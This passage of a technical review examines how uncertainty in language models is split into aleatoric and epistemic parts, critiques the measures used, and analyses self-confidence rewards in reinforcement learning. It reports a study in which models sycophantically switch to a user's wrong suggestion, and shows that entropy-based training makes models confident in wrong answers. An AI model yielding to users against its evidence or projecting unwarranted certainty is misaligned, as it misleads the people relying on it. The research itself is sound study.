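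That paper took two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the result with ten answers from one model. Adding the epistemic part to the aleatoric part raised the average AUROC for predicting errors by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

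These gains show that it helps to consult other models, but they do not validate the division into two parts. In the sum, the model's agreement with itself cancels out:

$$\text{aleatoric} + \text{epistemic} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,q)].$$

Total uncertainty is how much the model's answers differ from those of other models. Used alone, the epistemic part did worse than the aleatoric part on seven of the ten datasets, as measured by the error rate on the remaining answers when a system withholds its most uncertain ones.

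Disagreement is also a poor sign of ignorance when a task has many good solutions. The epistemic part did worst on datasets such as news summaries, where different models can write different valid answers. *Doc2CI* (2026) found something similar when models wrote configuration files for automated software builds. Of 86 large disagreements between models, only 18 came from genuine failures. In one case, two models used different but correct settings for the same version of an operating system.

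### Why large models can agree and still be wrong

Comparing models cannot reveal an error they share, such as a misconception common in their training text. Increasing the models' size may also reduce disagreement between them. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) compares groups of networks instead of single networks to explain why.

In an ensemble of small networks that predict the coin with either two heads or two tails, half are again certain of heads and half of tails, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If each member is instead the average of several randomly chosen small networks, every member's prediction gets closer to 50/50 as these groups get larger.

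| Small networks per group | Mutual information between groups (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.007 |

The overall prediction stays at 50/50, so the total uncertainty remains 1 bit, and the ensemble formula counts the missing disagreement as aleatoric. The networks inside each group still disagree, but comparing the groups' averages no longer shows this. If 70% of the small networks gave the same wrong answer, every large group would favor that answer, with a probability of about 0.7.

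Kirsch hypothesizes that a single large network resembles such a group, because its wide layers average over many internal parts. One theory shows that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their random starting values. The members of an ensemble of these networks would therefore never disagree, even if they had learned very little.

Experiments support the result for explicit groups. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them house numbers. Disagreement between groups of classifiers about these unfamiliar images fell sharply as the groups grew. The evidence about single networks is less direct. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting larger networks into parts brought some disagreement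 back. But the wider digit networks were slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, so the measure remained useful even though disagreement fell. These experiments used small networks and vision models, and it is still unknown whether the same averaging happens inside language models.

### A larger model as the reference

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as a stand-in for the truth, since larger models usually know more. For example, anyone who knows the lake Vänern can be nearly certain that the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is "Sweden". Many continuations are possible after "Vänern is". A small model may be uncertain in both places, but a large model should be uncertain only in the second.

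The researchers ran a small and a large Llama model on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They selected tokens for which the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the small model's activations, so the large model is not needed after training.

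With models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94. The small model's entropy scored only 0.54, and an ensemble of 14 fine-tuned variants of its last layer scored 0.64. The Wikipedia probe also had an AUROC of 0.82 on code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned the habits of Wikipedia writers.

These scores exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers left out tokens for which the large model's entropy fell between the two ranges. Including those tokens and dividing the classes at 1 bit lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair. The labels are also imperfect, because a token is labeled aleatoric if neither model knows the fact, and the large model's confidence counts as knowledge even when it is wrong. The method works on single tokens, so uncertainty about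 wording can be mistaken for uncertainty about facts. It also starts from tokens on which the small model is uncertain, so it does not cover that model's confident mistakes.

### Showing the model an answer

One can estimate epistemic uncertainty without a larger model by giving the model an answer and measuring how much its prediction changes. Johnson and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers for this test. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to existing language models. Its method, iterative prompting, repeats a question with earlier answers added to the prompt and takes inconsistent changes in the model's probabilities as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

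Iterative prompting helps mainly when questions have several right answers. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, it adds little on ordinary questions with one answer. In the tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues described earlier, it was also much worse than semantic entropy at predicting errors on TriviaQA.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested a similar method on a problem with known answer probabilities. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on questions made of bits, each with a one-bit answer. For half the questions, the answer was chosen at random once and then fixed, so the model could memorize it. For the others, the answer was a new coin toss every time. The first bit of the question indicated which kind it was. On two example questions, one of each kind, the model initially gave both answers about the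 same probability. After seeing an answer in the prompt, it consistently shifted its prediction towards that answer on the fixed-answer question, even when the answer shown was wrong, but did not change its prediction on the coin-toss question.

This shows that a language model can learn to respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, although real questions do not begin with a bit that identifies the kind. For real text, the researchers took the small model's three most probable next tokens. For each token, they gave the model the prompt followed by that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the prompt again. They used the lowest entropy among the three new predictions as the score, with low values indicating epistemic uncertainty. Measured against the larger-model labels, this score had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, compared with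 0.56 for the original entropy. For Pythia, another family of models, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.54. In a separate comparison, removing the document marker lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56, so the method depends on how the prompt presents the answer.

A model may also change its answer because it tends to agree with whatever it reads. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this with difficult multiple-choice questions. They first sampled each model's answers 50 or 100 times. In a separate conversation, the model chose an answer, and a user then suggested a new, wrong option. The table shows how often two models switched to that option.

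| Questions | GPT-5.4: samples all agreed | GPT-5.4: samples differed | Llama 3.3 70B: samples all agreed | Llama 3.3 70B: samples differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 10.0% | 53.6% |

Models usually switched to the user's suggestion more often when they were uncertain, which supports the idea behind iterative prompting. But on medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 switched almost as often when its samples had all agreed as when they had disagreed. Guo and colleagues attribute the switches after complete agreement to sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. That probably overstates sycophancy, because a model's samples can all agree on an answer that is only a guess. A user's suggestion also puts more pressure on a model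 than an earlier answer in a separate document. Still, a change of answer is weak evidence of ignorance unless we know how easily that model changes its answers in general.

### Intervening in the activations

A model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. It may be uncertain because the examples conflict or because it has not identified the task. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, try to separate these two sources of uncertainty by strengthening the model's internal representation of the task.

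One method starts by finding the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that matter most for the task. It shuffles the labels in the prompt's examples, which usually makes the model less accurate. It then replaces one head's activation at a time with that head's average from correctly labeled prompts, and keeps the 20 heads that do most to restore the probability of the right answer. For a new prompt, it adds up those heads' activations at the last token and inserts the sum about a third of the way through the network. The entropy of the resulting prediction is the aleatoric estimate. Subtracting this from the entropy of the ordinary prediction gives the epistemic estimate.

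In one test, the researchers flipped a chosen share of the labels in the examples to control how much the evidence conflicted. The table shows the rank correlation between that share and two measures on multiple-choice questions about word meanings.

| Model | Ordinary entropy | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.177 | 0.167 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.385 | 0.424 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.734 | 0.798 |
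| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.546 | 0.657 |

The intervention usually helped, but ordinary entropy did nearly as well for most of these models. A second test mixed examples with one right answer and examples with two. On Llama 2 7B, the correlations were 0.640 for the estimate and 0.514 for entropy. On the 70B model, they were 0.292 and 0.208.

To test epistemic uncertainty, Chung and colleagues reworded the questions and added odd characters without changing their meaning. A good aleatoric estimate should not react to these changes. The estimate's correlation with the amount of change was 0.148 for Llama 2 7B, somewhat lower than the 0.213 for entropy, but for Qwen2.5 7B the two were almost equal at 0.289 and 0.295. This tests the epistemic estimate only indirectly. The epistemic estimate can be negative because the method uses a single intervention, which can raise the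 entropy. The method also requires choosing the layer and number of heads separately for each model.

### Costs and standards of comparison

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in what their tests can show. The table lists the computation per question, or per token for the two methods that work on tokens, excluding any training or setup.

| Method | Work | Access needed | Compared with |
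|---|---|---|---|
| Input clarification | Up to 100 answers, plus writing the clarifications | Text | Ambiguity labels, errors |
| Spectral decomposition | The same, plus embeddings | Text | Ambiguity labels, errors |
| Second model reads the answers | 10 answers and an analysis | Text | Uncertainty after clarification |
| Cross-model disagreement | 10 answers from five models | Text | Errors |
| Probe trained with a larger model | One run of the small model | Activations | The larger model's entropy |
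| Repeated prompt with a hint | Four runs | Token probabilities | Known probabilities in an artificial task, the larger model's entropy |
| Intervention in the activations | Two runs | Activations | Share of flipped labels, errors |

Probes take the least compute to use, but they need labeled training data. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect ambiguous medical questions before the model answers them. One example is "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" from someone who gives no medical details. They used a language model to create vague training questions by rewriting clear ones. Asking users for clarification when the probe detected ambiguity improved accuracy by 9.48% on average. The probe avoids repeated sampling, but it estimates only ambiguity, and it may partly detect the style of the rewritten questions.

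Predicting errors is a useful test of total uncertainty but a poor test of how it is divided, because either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty can lead to a wrong answer. Ambiguity labels test only the aleatoric part. A larger model's entropy tests both parts, but only as far as the larger model is right. Flipped labels test whether an estimate rises with the noise, but not whether its size is correct. The artificial bit questions have known exact probabilities, but they are far simpler than real text. On the real questions for which Tomov and colleagues estimated the distribution of answers, ensemble disagreement did little better than chance.

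## Whether epistemic uncertainty is the reducible kind

Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as the part that nothing can remove. Input clarification classifies the spread between two readings of a question as aleatoric, even though the user could remove it by saying which reading they meant. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is the definition, the measures, or dividing uncertainty into two kinds at all.

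### The standard view

Hüllermeier and Waegeman define epistemic uncertainty as the part that additional information can reduce, and their survey presents mutual information as a common way to measure it. A coin of unknown bias shows why this measure seems to fit the definition. If every bias is equally likely at first, the mutual information between the bias and the next toss is 0.28 bits. If half the tosses are heads, it falls to 0.03 bits after 20 tosses and 0.004 after 200. The forecast for the next toss is 50% at all three points, so total uncertainty stays at 1 bit. An observer can therefore use mutual information, but not the forecast, to judge whether more tosses are worthwhile.

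Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means. Suppose two species of mushroom overlap in size but differ in color. A classifier given only their size will stay uncertain about medium-sized mushrooms however many examples it gets, but adding color would remove this uncertainty. They therefore define the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only for a fixed setting, which includes the inputs, the possible answers, the class of models and the distribution of the data. *JUCAL* (2026) also acknowledges that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

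Even in a fixed setting, researchers can disagree about which uncertainty is epistemic. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it as long as the model is a straight line, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

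### A hidden bit that the training data never reveal

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard definition and the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. In the proof's main example, an input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every training example has input 0 and a label set by a fair coin toss, independent of the hidden bit. The task is to predict the label for input 1, and that label always equals the hidden bit.

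The training examples carry no information about the hidden bit, so the best prediction is 50/50 however many examples there are. Someone who knew the bit would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the mutual information between the bit and the label stays at 1 bit. The standard measure therefore classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. This conflicts with the standard definition, under which none of it is epistemic because more of the same training data never reduces it. It can't be aleatoric either, because a single example with input 1 would remove it completely.

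Similarly, enrolling more adults in a drug trial won't reduce uncertainty about the drug's effect in children if that effect depends on an enzyme that makes no difference in adults.

Young concludes that reducibility belongs to the uncertainty together with a way of collecting data, and divides uncertainty into three kinds.

| Kind | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No data | The next toss of a fair coin |
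| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The bias of a coin that anyone can keep tossing |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The hidden bit |

The obvious defense is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because someone then has to say which data. Researchers also commonly rely on the narrower reading, that more data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty. They check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the dataset grows, and some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples of the same sort. Young's reply seems right to me in substance for the survey's version too, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold the distribution of the data fixed.

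The example may look contrived because no training data come from the informative region. Suppose instead that a share $\eta$ of the examples have input 1. The expected epistemic uncertainty after $n$ examples is then $(1-\eta)^n$ bits. If one example in a million is informative, 0.90 bits remain after 100,000 examples and 0.37 after a million. The definition is now technically correct, but anyone limited to 100,000 examples should still look elsewhere for information.

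### When data increase the epistemic part

Young also derives how much an observation $Z$ reduces epistemic uncertainty about a label $Y$ that depends on a hidden quantity $J$. Given the data so far, the expected reduction is

$$I(J;Z) - I(J;Z \mid Y).$$

The first term is the information $Z$ gives about $J$, and the second is the information $Z$ gives about $J$ once $Y$ is known. The difference can be negative. For example, if $J$ and $Y$ are independent fair coin flips and $Z$ indicates only whether they match, then $Z$ alone gives no information about $J$, but it determines $J$ once $Y$ is known.

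| | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the report | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the report, knowing $J$ would not help anyone predict $Y$. After the report, anyone who knew $J$ would also know $Y$, so the report has created a bit of epistemic uncertainty.

If data from the usual source reveal nothing about $J$, the first term is zero, and more such data can raise the epistemic part but not lower it. In one of Young's simulations, the epistemic part rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits as the dataset grew from 2 to 32 examples. Young calls such data harmful, which is too strong, because additional data cannot raise total uncertainty on average. The aleatoric part must therefore fall by at least as much as the epistemic part rises, and the table shows that the forecast gets no worse.

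### Disagreement that comes from training

In these examples, mutual information is a property of the problem. In practice, researchers estimate it from disagreement within an ensemble, which Young shows can depend on the training procedure instead.

When an ensemble is trained on many versions of the hidden-bit problem, good training removes the disagreement between its members, because the best prediction for input 1 is 50/50 and every member learns it. Young tested this with eight small networks on a version in which the label matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. To represent the uncertainty correctly, the ensemble would need half its members to favor each label, but training penalizes both halves for their confidence.

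The opposite can happen when a model has more parameters than examples. Many parameter settings then fit the data perfectly, and the starting values determine which one training reaches. For linear models, Young proves that the variance among ensemble members is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting values. Doubling that scale therefore quadruples the estimated uncertainty, even when the data and the question stay the same.

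Real ensembles lie somewhere between these two extremes. Young acknowledges earlier work showing that disagreement can be correct if the starting values come from a suitable prior and training stays anchored to them, but common practice meets neither condition.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, add that the mutual information of an ensemble of $M$ members cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, or 2.32 bits for five members. They trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles and then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The unfamiliar pictures did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the familiar ones. They propose to model separately how likely an input is under the training data. This would flag input 1 in Young's example as unfamiliar, but it would not show that one label there is enough to remove the uncertainty.

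Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies the reverse of the hidden bit case. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so data cannot determine which arrangement is right. Uncertainty about the parameters therefore remains even when there is nothing left to learn about the predictions.

### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

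In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticize mutual information more directly, showing that it lacks some of the properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. Such a measure should be highest when every bias of a coin is equally likely, because an observer with that belief knows the least. It should also stay the same when a belief shifts along the scale without getting wider or narrower.

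| Belief about the chance of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Anything from 0.6 to 1, equally likely | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The observer in the second row has ruled out all but two biases, yet has the highest epistemic uncertainty as measured by mutual information. The last two beliefs are equally wide, but their epistemic uncertainty differs. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

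Defenders of mutual information can answer that it measures how much learning the coin's bias would reduce uncertainty about the next toss, not how uncertain the bias itself is. Learning the bias would settle the toss in the second row but would usually leave it uncertain in the first. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are mathematically correct, so the disagreement is about which kind of ignorance matters. Someone who only has to predict the toss has good reason to prefer mutual information.

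Wimmer and colleagues' objection to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together is harder to answer. A learner with no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the outcome is a coin toss. The aleatoric part is also only the learner's estimate, so it changes with how much the learner knows. When they enlarged the training set for a standard image-recognition task, the estimate fell, although the images were no less ambiguous.

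Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be almost interchangeable in practice. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a benchmark of twelve methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. At the upper end, both estimates rank inputs almost identically, so the second adds almost no information.

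### Starting from a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes to replace the division. Bickford Smith and colleagues begin with a decision and a loss, and define uncertainty as the loss that a forecaster expects from the best available action. Let $h[p_n]$ be that expected loss after $n$ observations, and let $\pi$ be a plan for collecting $m$ more. The value of the plan is

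$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[h[p_{n+m}]\bigr].$$

The reducible part of the uncertainty is the expected reduction in loss from an unlimited number of further observations, and the irreducible part is the expected loss that remains. Both depend on the loss function, the learning method and the plan for collecting observations. In the hidden-bit example, collecting only examples of input 0 removes none of the uncertainty, while collecting one example of input 1 removes all of it.

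The choice of loss matters just as much. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% probability, and a further test would move this to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The test doesn't help if she only has to guess whether the event will happen, because she would guess "yes" either way. But if she has to state a probability and is scored by logarithmic loss, the test lowers her expected loss by 0.05 bits.

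This approach avoids the contradiction that Young found, but its quantities are hard to obtain. The forecaster doesn't know what the new data will be, so she has to estimate these quantities by simulating the data with her current model, which may be wrong about the things she wants to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as one such estimate. In simple simulations with little data, it was often far from the eventual fall in a model's entropy. They therefore recommend estimating how much a limited amount of new data would help, rather than dividing uncertainty into permanent parts. They also admit that the right loss can be hard to specify, and a general-purpose assistant serves users with very different losses.

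### When the model can ask a question

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division loses its meaning in conversation. For example, a user might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. From the question alone, no model could do better than spread its probability over several dates, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the model can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty also looks epistemic. If the model decides not to ask, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again, even though the film, the question and the model's knowledge are the same. Kirchhof and colleagues follow Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in treating the label as the modeler's choice about what to try to reduce.

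A label that depends on the available actions can still be useful, as long as someone names the actions. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an available experiment can reduce. For a language model, the experiment may be adding any context, such as a clarification or a retrieved document. The reducible part is the average fall in the entropy of the model's answers once it receives that context. When the context is a clarification, this is the quantity Hou and colleagues call aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to that label because Hou and colleagues also suggest reducing this uncertainty by asking the user for clarification. In the earlier World Series example, a clarification would remove 1 of the model's 1.5 bits of uncertainty on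 average, and a baseball almanac would remove the other half bit, so all of the uncertainty is reducible.

A document with a false answer could lower the model's entropy as much as one with the correct answer, so a fall in entropy doesn't necessarily mean a gain in accuracy. Kirchhof and colleagues also point out that a clarifying question is useless if the user doesn't know the missing detail.

### What a language model could still find out

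A language model may be uncertain about a fixed answer for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason for the uncertainty | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the training text, but the model did not learn it | A minor poet's birth year | More training, a larger model or a search |
| The answer is not in the training text | A clause in a user's contract | The contract |
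| The answer takes too much computation | The product of two 20-digit numbers | Longer reasoning or a calculator |

The contract is a case of Young's third kind, because no amount of additional web text would reduce the model's uncertainty about it. The poet's birth year may be close to this kind in practice if only one page in a billion mentions the poet.

The model's uncertainty about the multiplication doesn't fit the standard definition of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The question determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty, and the model's uncertainty doesn't come from a missing observation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that standard information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom number generator's starting value determines its output, but the output can look random to an observer with limited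 time. How much of that observer's uncertainty can be reduced depends on the available computation as well as the data.

Tools change which uncertainty a model can remove, even if its parameters stay the same. If a question depends on a clause in a contract, a model that can open the file can read the clause; otherwise it can only guess or abstain. Similarly, a limit on the length of its reasoning can force a model to guess at a problem it could otherwise solve.

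It is difficult to tell from a model's behavior why it is uncertain. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores, each matched to a remedy. Variation across paraphrases of a question suggests asking for clarification, variation across fine-tuned versions of the model suggests retrieval, and variation across repeated samples suggests changing how the program picks tokens. On trivia questions, the first and third scores predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.76 for two models. The second score, meant to detect missing knowledge, had an AUROC of 0.50 for both models, no better than chance.

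Young's results would lead us to expect that failure, because the five versions of each model differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous, so the paraphrase score mostly detects sensitivity to wording, which a clarification from the user may not fix. Predicting errors also doesn't show that the suggested remedy would correct them.

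### Naming the source and the decision

These objections do not rule out a more specific statement of what could be learned, from which source, and for which decision. For example, suppose a user asks whether a pharmacy is open on a holiday to decide whether to drive there, and the model gives "open" a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that the pharmacy's website is right 95% of the time, and the staff always give the right answer by phone.

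| Source | Chance of a wrong decision | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | – |
| Longer reasoning without new facts | 0.40 | 0 |
| Website | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Phone call | 0 | 0.40 |

If the effort of calling cancels out 0.10 of its benefit and the website takes no effort, the website is the better choice. For a user who only wants the pharmacy's address, information about opening hours is worth nothing from either source.

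"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still convenient shorthand once the source and the decision are fixed, and Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms are useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label. But a system that reports only "0.97 bits, mostly epistemic" leaves the user to work out whether to search, call or give up. A prediction that a search will cut the error rate from 40% to 5% is more specific, and someone can test it by running the searches for many questions with that prediction and counting the errors.

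## Using the model's own entropy as a training signal

Several training methods rely entirely on a model's own entropy, which is easy to obtain because it needs no outside check. Some reward low entropy because confident answers are more often right. Others select questions with high entropy because a model may have the most to learn where it is uncertain. But a model can have low entropy about something it doesn't know, and its entropy can also be high because the outcome depends on chance.

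### Rewards without reference answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually compares each final answer with a reference, but reference answers to hard problems are hard to obtain. Several groups have instead used the model's own confidence as the reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) rewards responses whose token distributions have low entropy on average. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) rewards "self-certainty", which is high when those distributions are far from uniform. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang et al., 2025) tries both token entropy and the log probability of the whole response.

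Majority voting needs only the final answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers a question several times, the most common answer serves as the reference answer, and every response that matches it earns a reward of 1. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* similarly minimizes semantic entropy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the reward for this second method as the share of samples in the response's semantic class.

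For a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and token distributions $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the rewards are as follows.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ |
| Log probability | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 |
| Semantic agreement | Share of samples with the same meaning |

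### The gains and their conditions

These rewards can improve accuracy considerably. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several of them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with a reward for answering in the required format and a random reward of 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Reward | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
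|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.762 | 0.423 | 0.110 | 0.311 |
| Format only | 0.774 | 0.458 | 0.156 | 0.338 |
| Random | 0.774 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.342 |
| Majority vote | 0.822 | 0.521 | 0.172 | 0.346 |
| Self-certainty | 0.783 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.337 |
| Negative token entropy | 0.823 | 0.518 | 0.270 | 0.365 |

Confidence rewards usually beat the format reward, so the model learned more than where to put its answer. But even random rewards helped, which suggests that part of the gain comes from training of almost any kind. The models also trained on the test questions, without the answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the entropy reward's large lead over majority voting there is about three problems.

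Training with reference answers is a more demanding comparison. Agarwal and colleagues used the token-entropy reward to raise a Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%, while two methods that used reference answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%. They decided when to stop each run using scores on a validation set, which presumably had answers, so the process was not entirely free of labels. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. Using self-certainty as the reward gave a slightly lower score than using reference answers on MATH500 (61.2% against 63.6%) but a much higher one on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (15.3% against 8.5%).

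The gains depend on how well the model's confidence already predicts correctness. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reference answers raised its average on the same five mathematics tests from 19.6% to 25.6%, while training with entropy rewards raised it only to between 19.9% and 20.5%. Entropy rewards also left a Qwen model's accuracy at predicting an individual's values in new situations almost unchanged, at about 66%.

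This suggests that the rewards mostly help a model use abilities it already has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabeled example and about ten training steps, which is too little to teach much mathematics. The model was pretrained only on strictly filtered data, so it probably had not memorized the test answers either.

### Certainty without knowledge

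He and colleagues work out what majority voting does to a single question. Reward maximization reweights the model's answers, as described earlier, and here the most common answer gets the extra weight. If its probability is $p$ and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the current model, a full round of optimization changes $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The next round starts from $p'$ and rewards the same answer again. The table shows the result for $\beta = 1$. The question has one right and one wrong answer in the first two cases, and three valid answers in the third.

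| Rounds | Right answer starts at 0.6 | Right answer starts at 0.4 | Three valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.21 / 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

The model becomes certain in every case. Where the right answer started at 0.4, the model's entropy of 0.97 bits had correctly reflected its doubt, and training made it certain of the wrong answer. The question with three valid answers involved no ignorance, so training only removed legitimate variety. Because the vote goes to the most common answer, a right answer that starts at 0.4 can still win if the remaining 0.6 is split among wrong answers that each have less than 0.4.

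*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's favored answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is right. Real training updates cover only part of a round in the proof, but they move in the same direction. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. The model's top answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original choice.

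Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions. On 50 of them, its most probable answer has probability 0.9 and is right 45 times, and on the other 50, it has probability 0.6 and is right 30 times. Training then raises the probability of each of these answers to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 67% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the favorite answer | 75% | 75% |
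| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

After training, a single answer is right more often, but only as often as a majority vote over several samples was before. The model's confidence also no longer helps identify which favorite answers to check. Training with a correctness-only reward can preserve some of that information, but here the probability of every favorite answer rises to 1. Recalibration could lower all these confidences to 0.75, but it could not restore their original ranking.

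### When wrong votes cancel out

This calculation treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this explains why training on majority votes often works almost as well as training on reference answers. In a typical batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from training on that question. A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, and many wrong votes do harm only if they push the parameters in the same direction.

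Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong votes, and the resulting errors point in unrelated directions. Suppose also that each error is as large as a correct contribution, and that correct contributions have an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ with each other. The error in the whole update, relative to the correct update, is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1 + (B-1)\rho}}.$$

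When 40% of votes are wrong and $\rho = 0.02$, close to what the researchers measured on one model, the relative error falls from 0.63 for a single question to 0.26 for 256 questions and 0.07 for 4,096.

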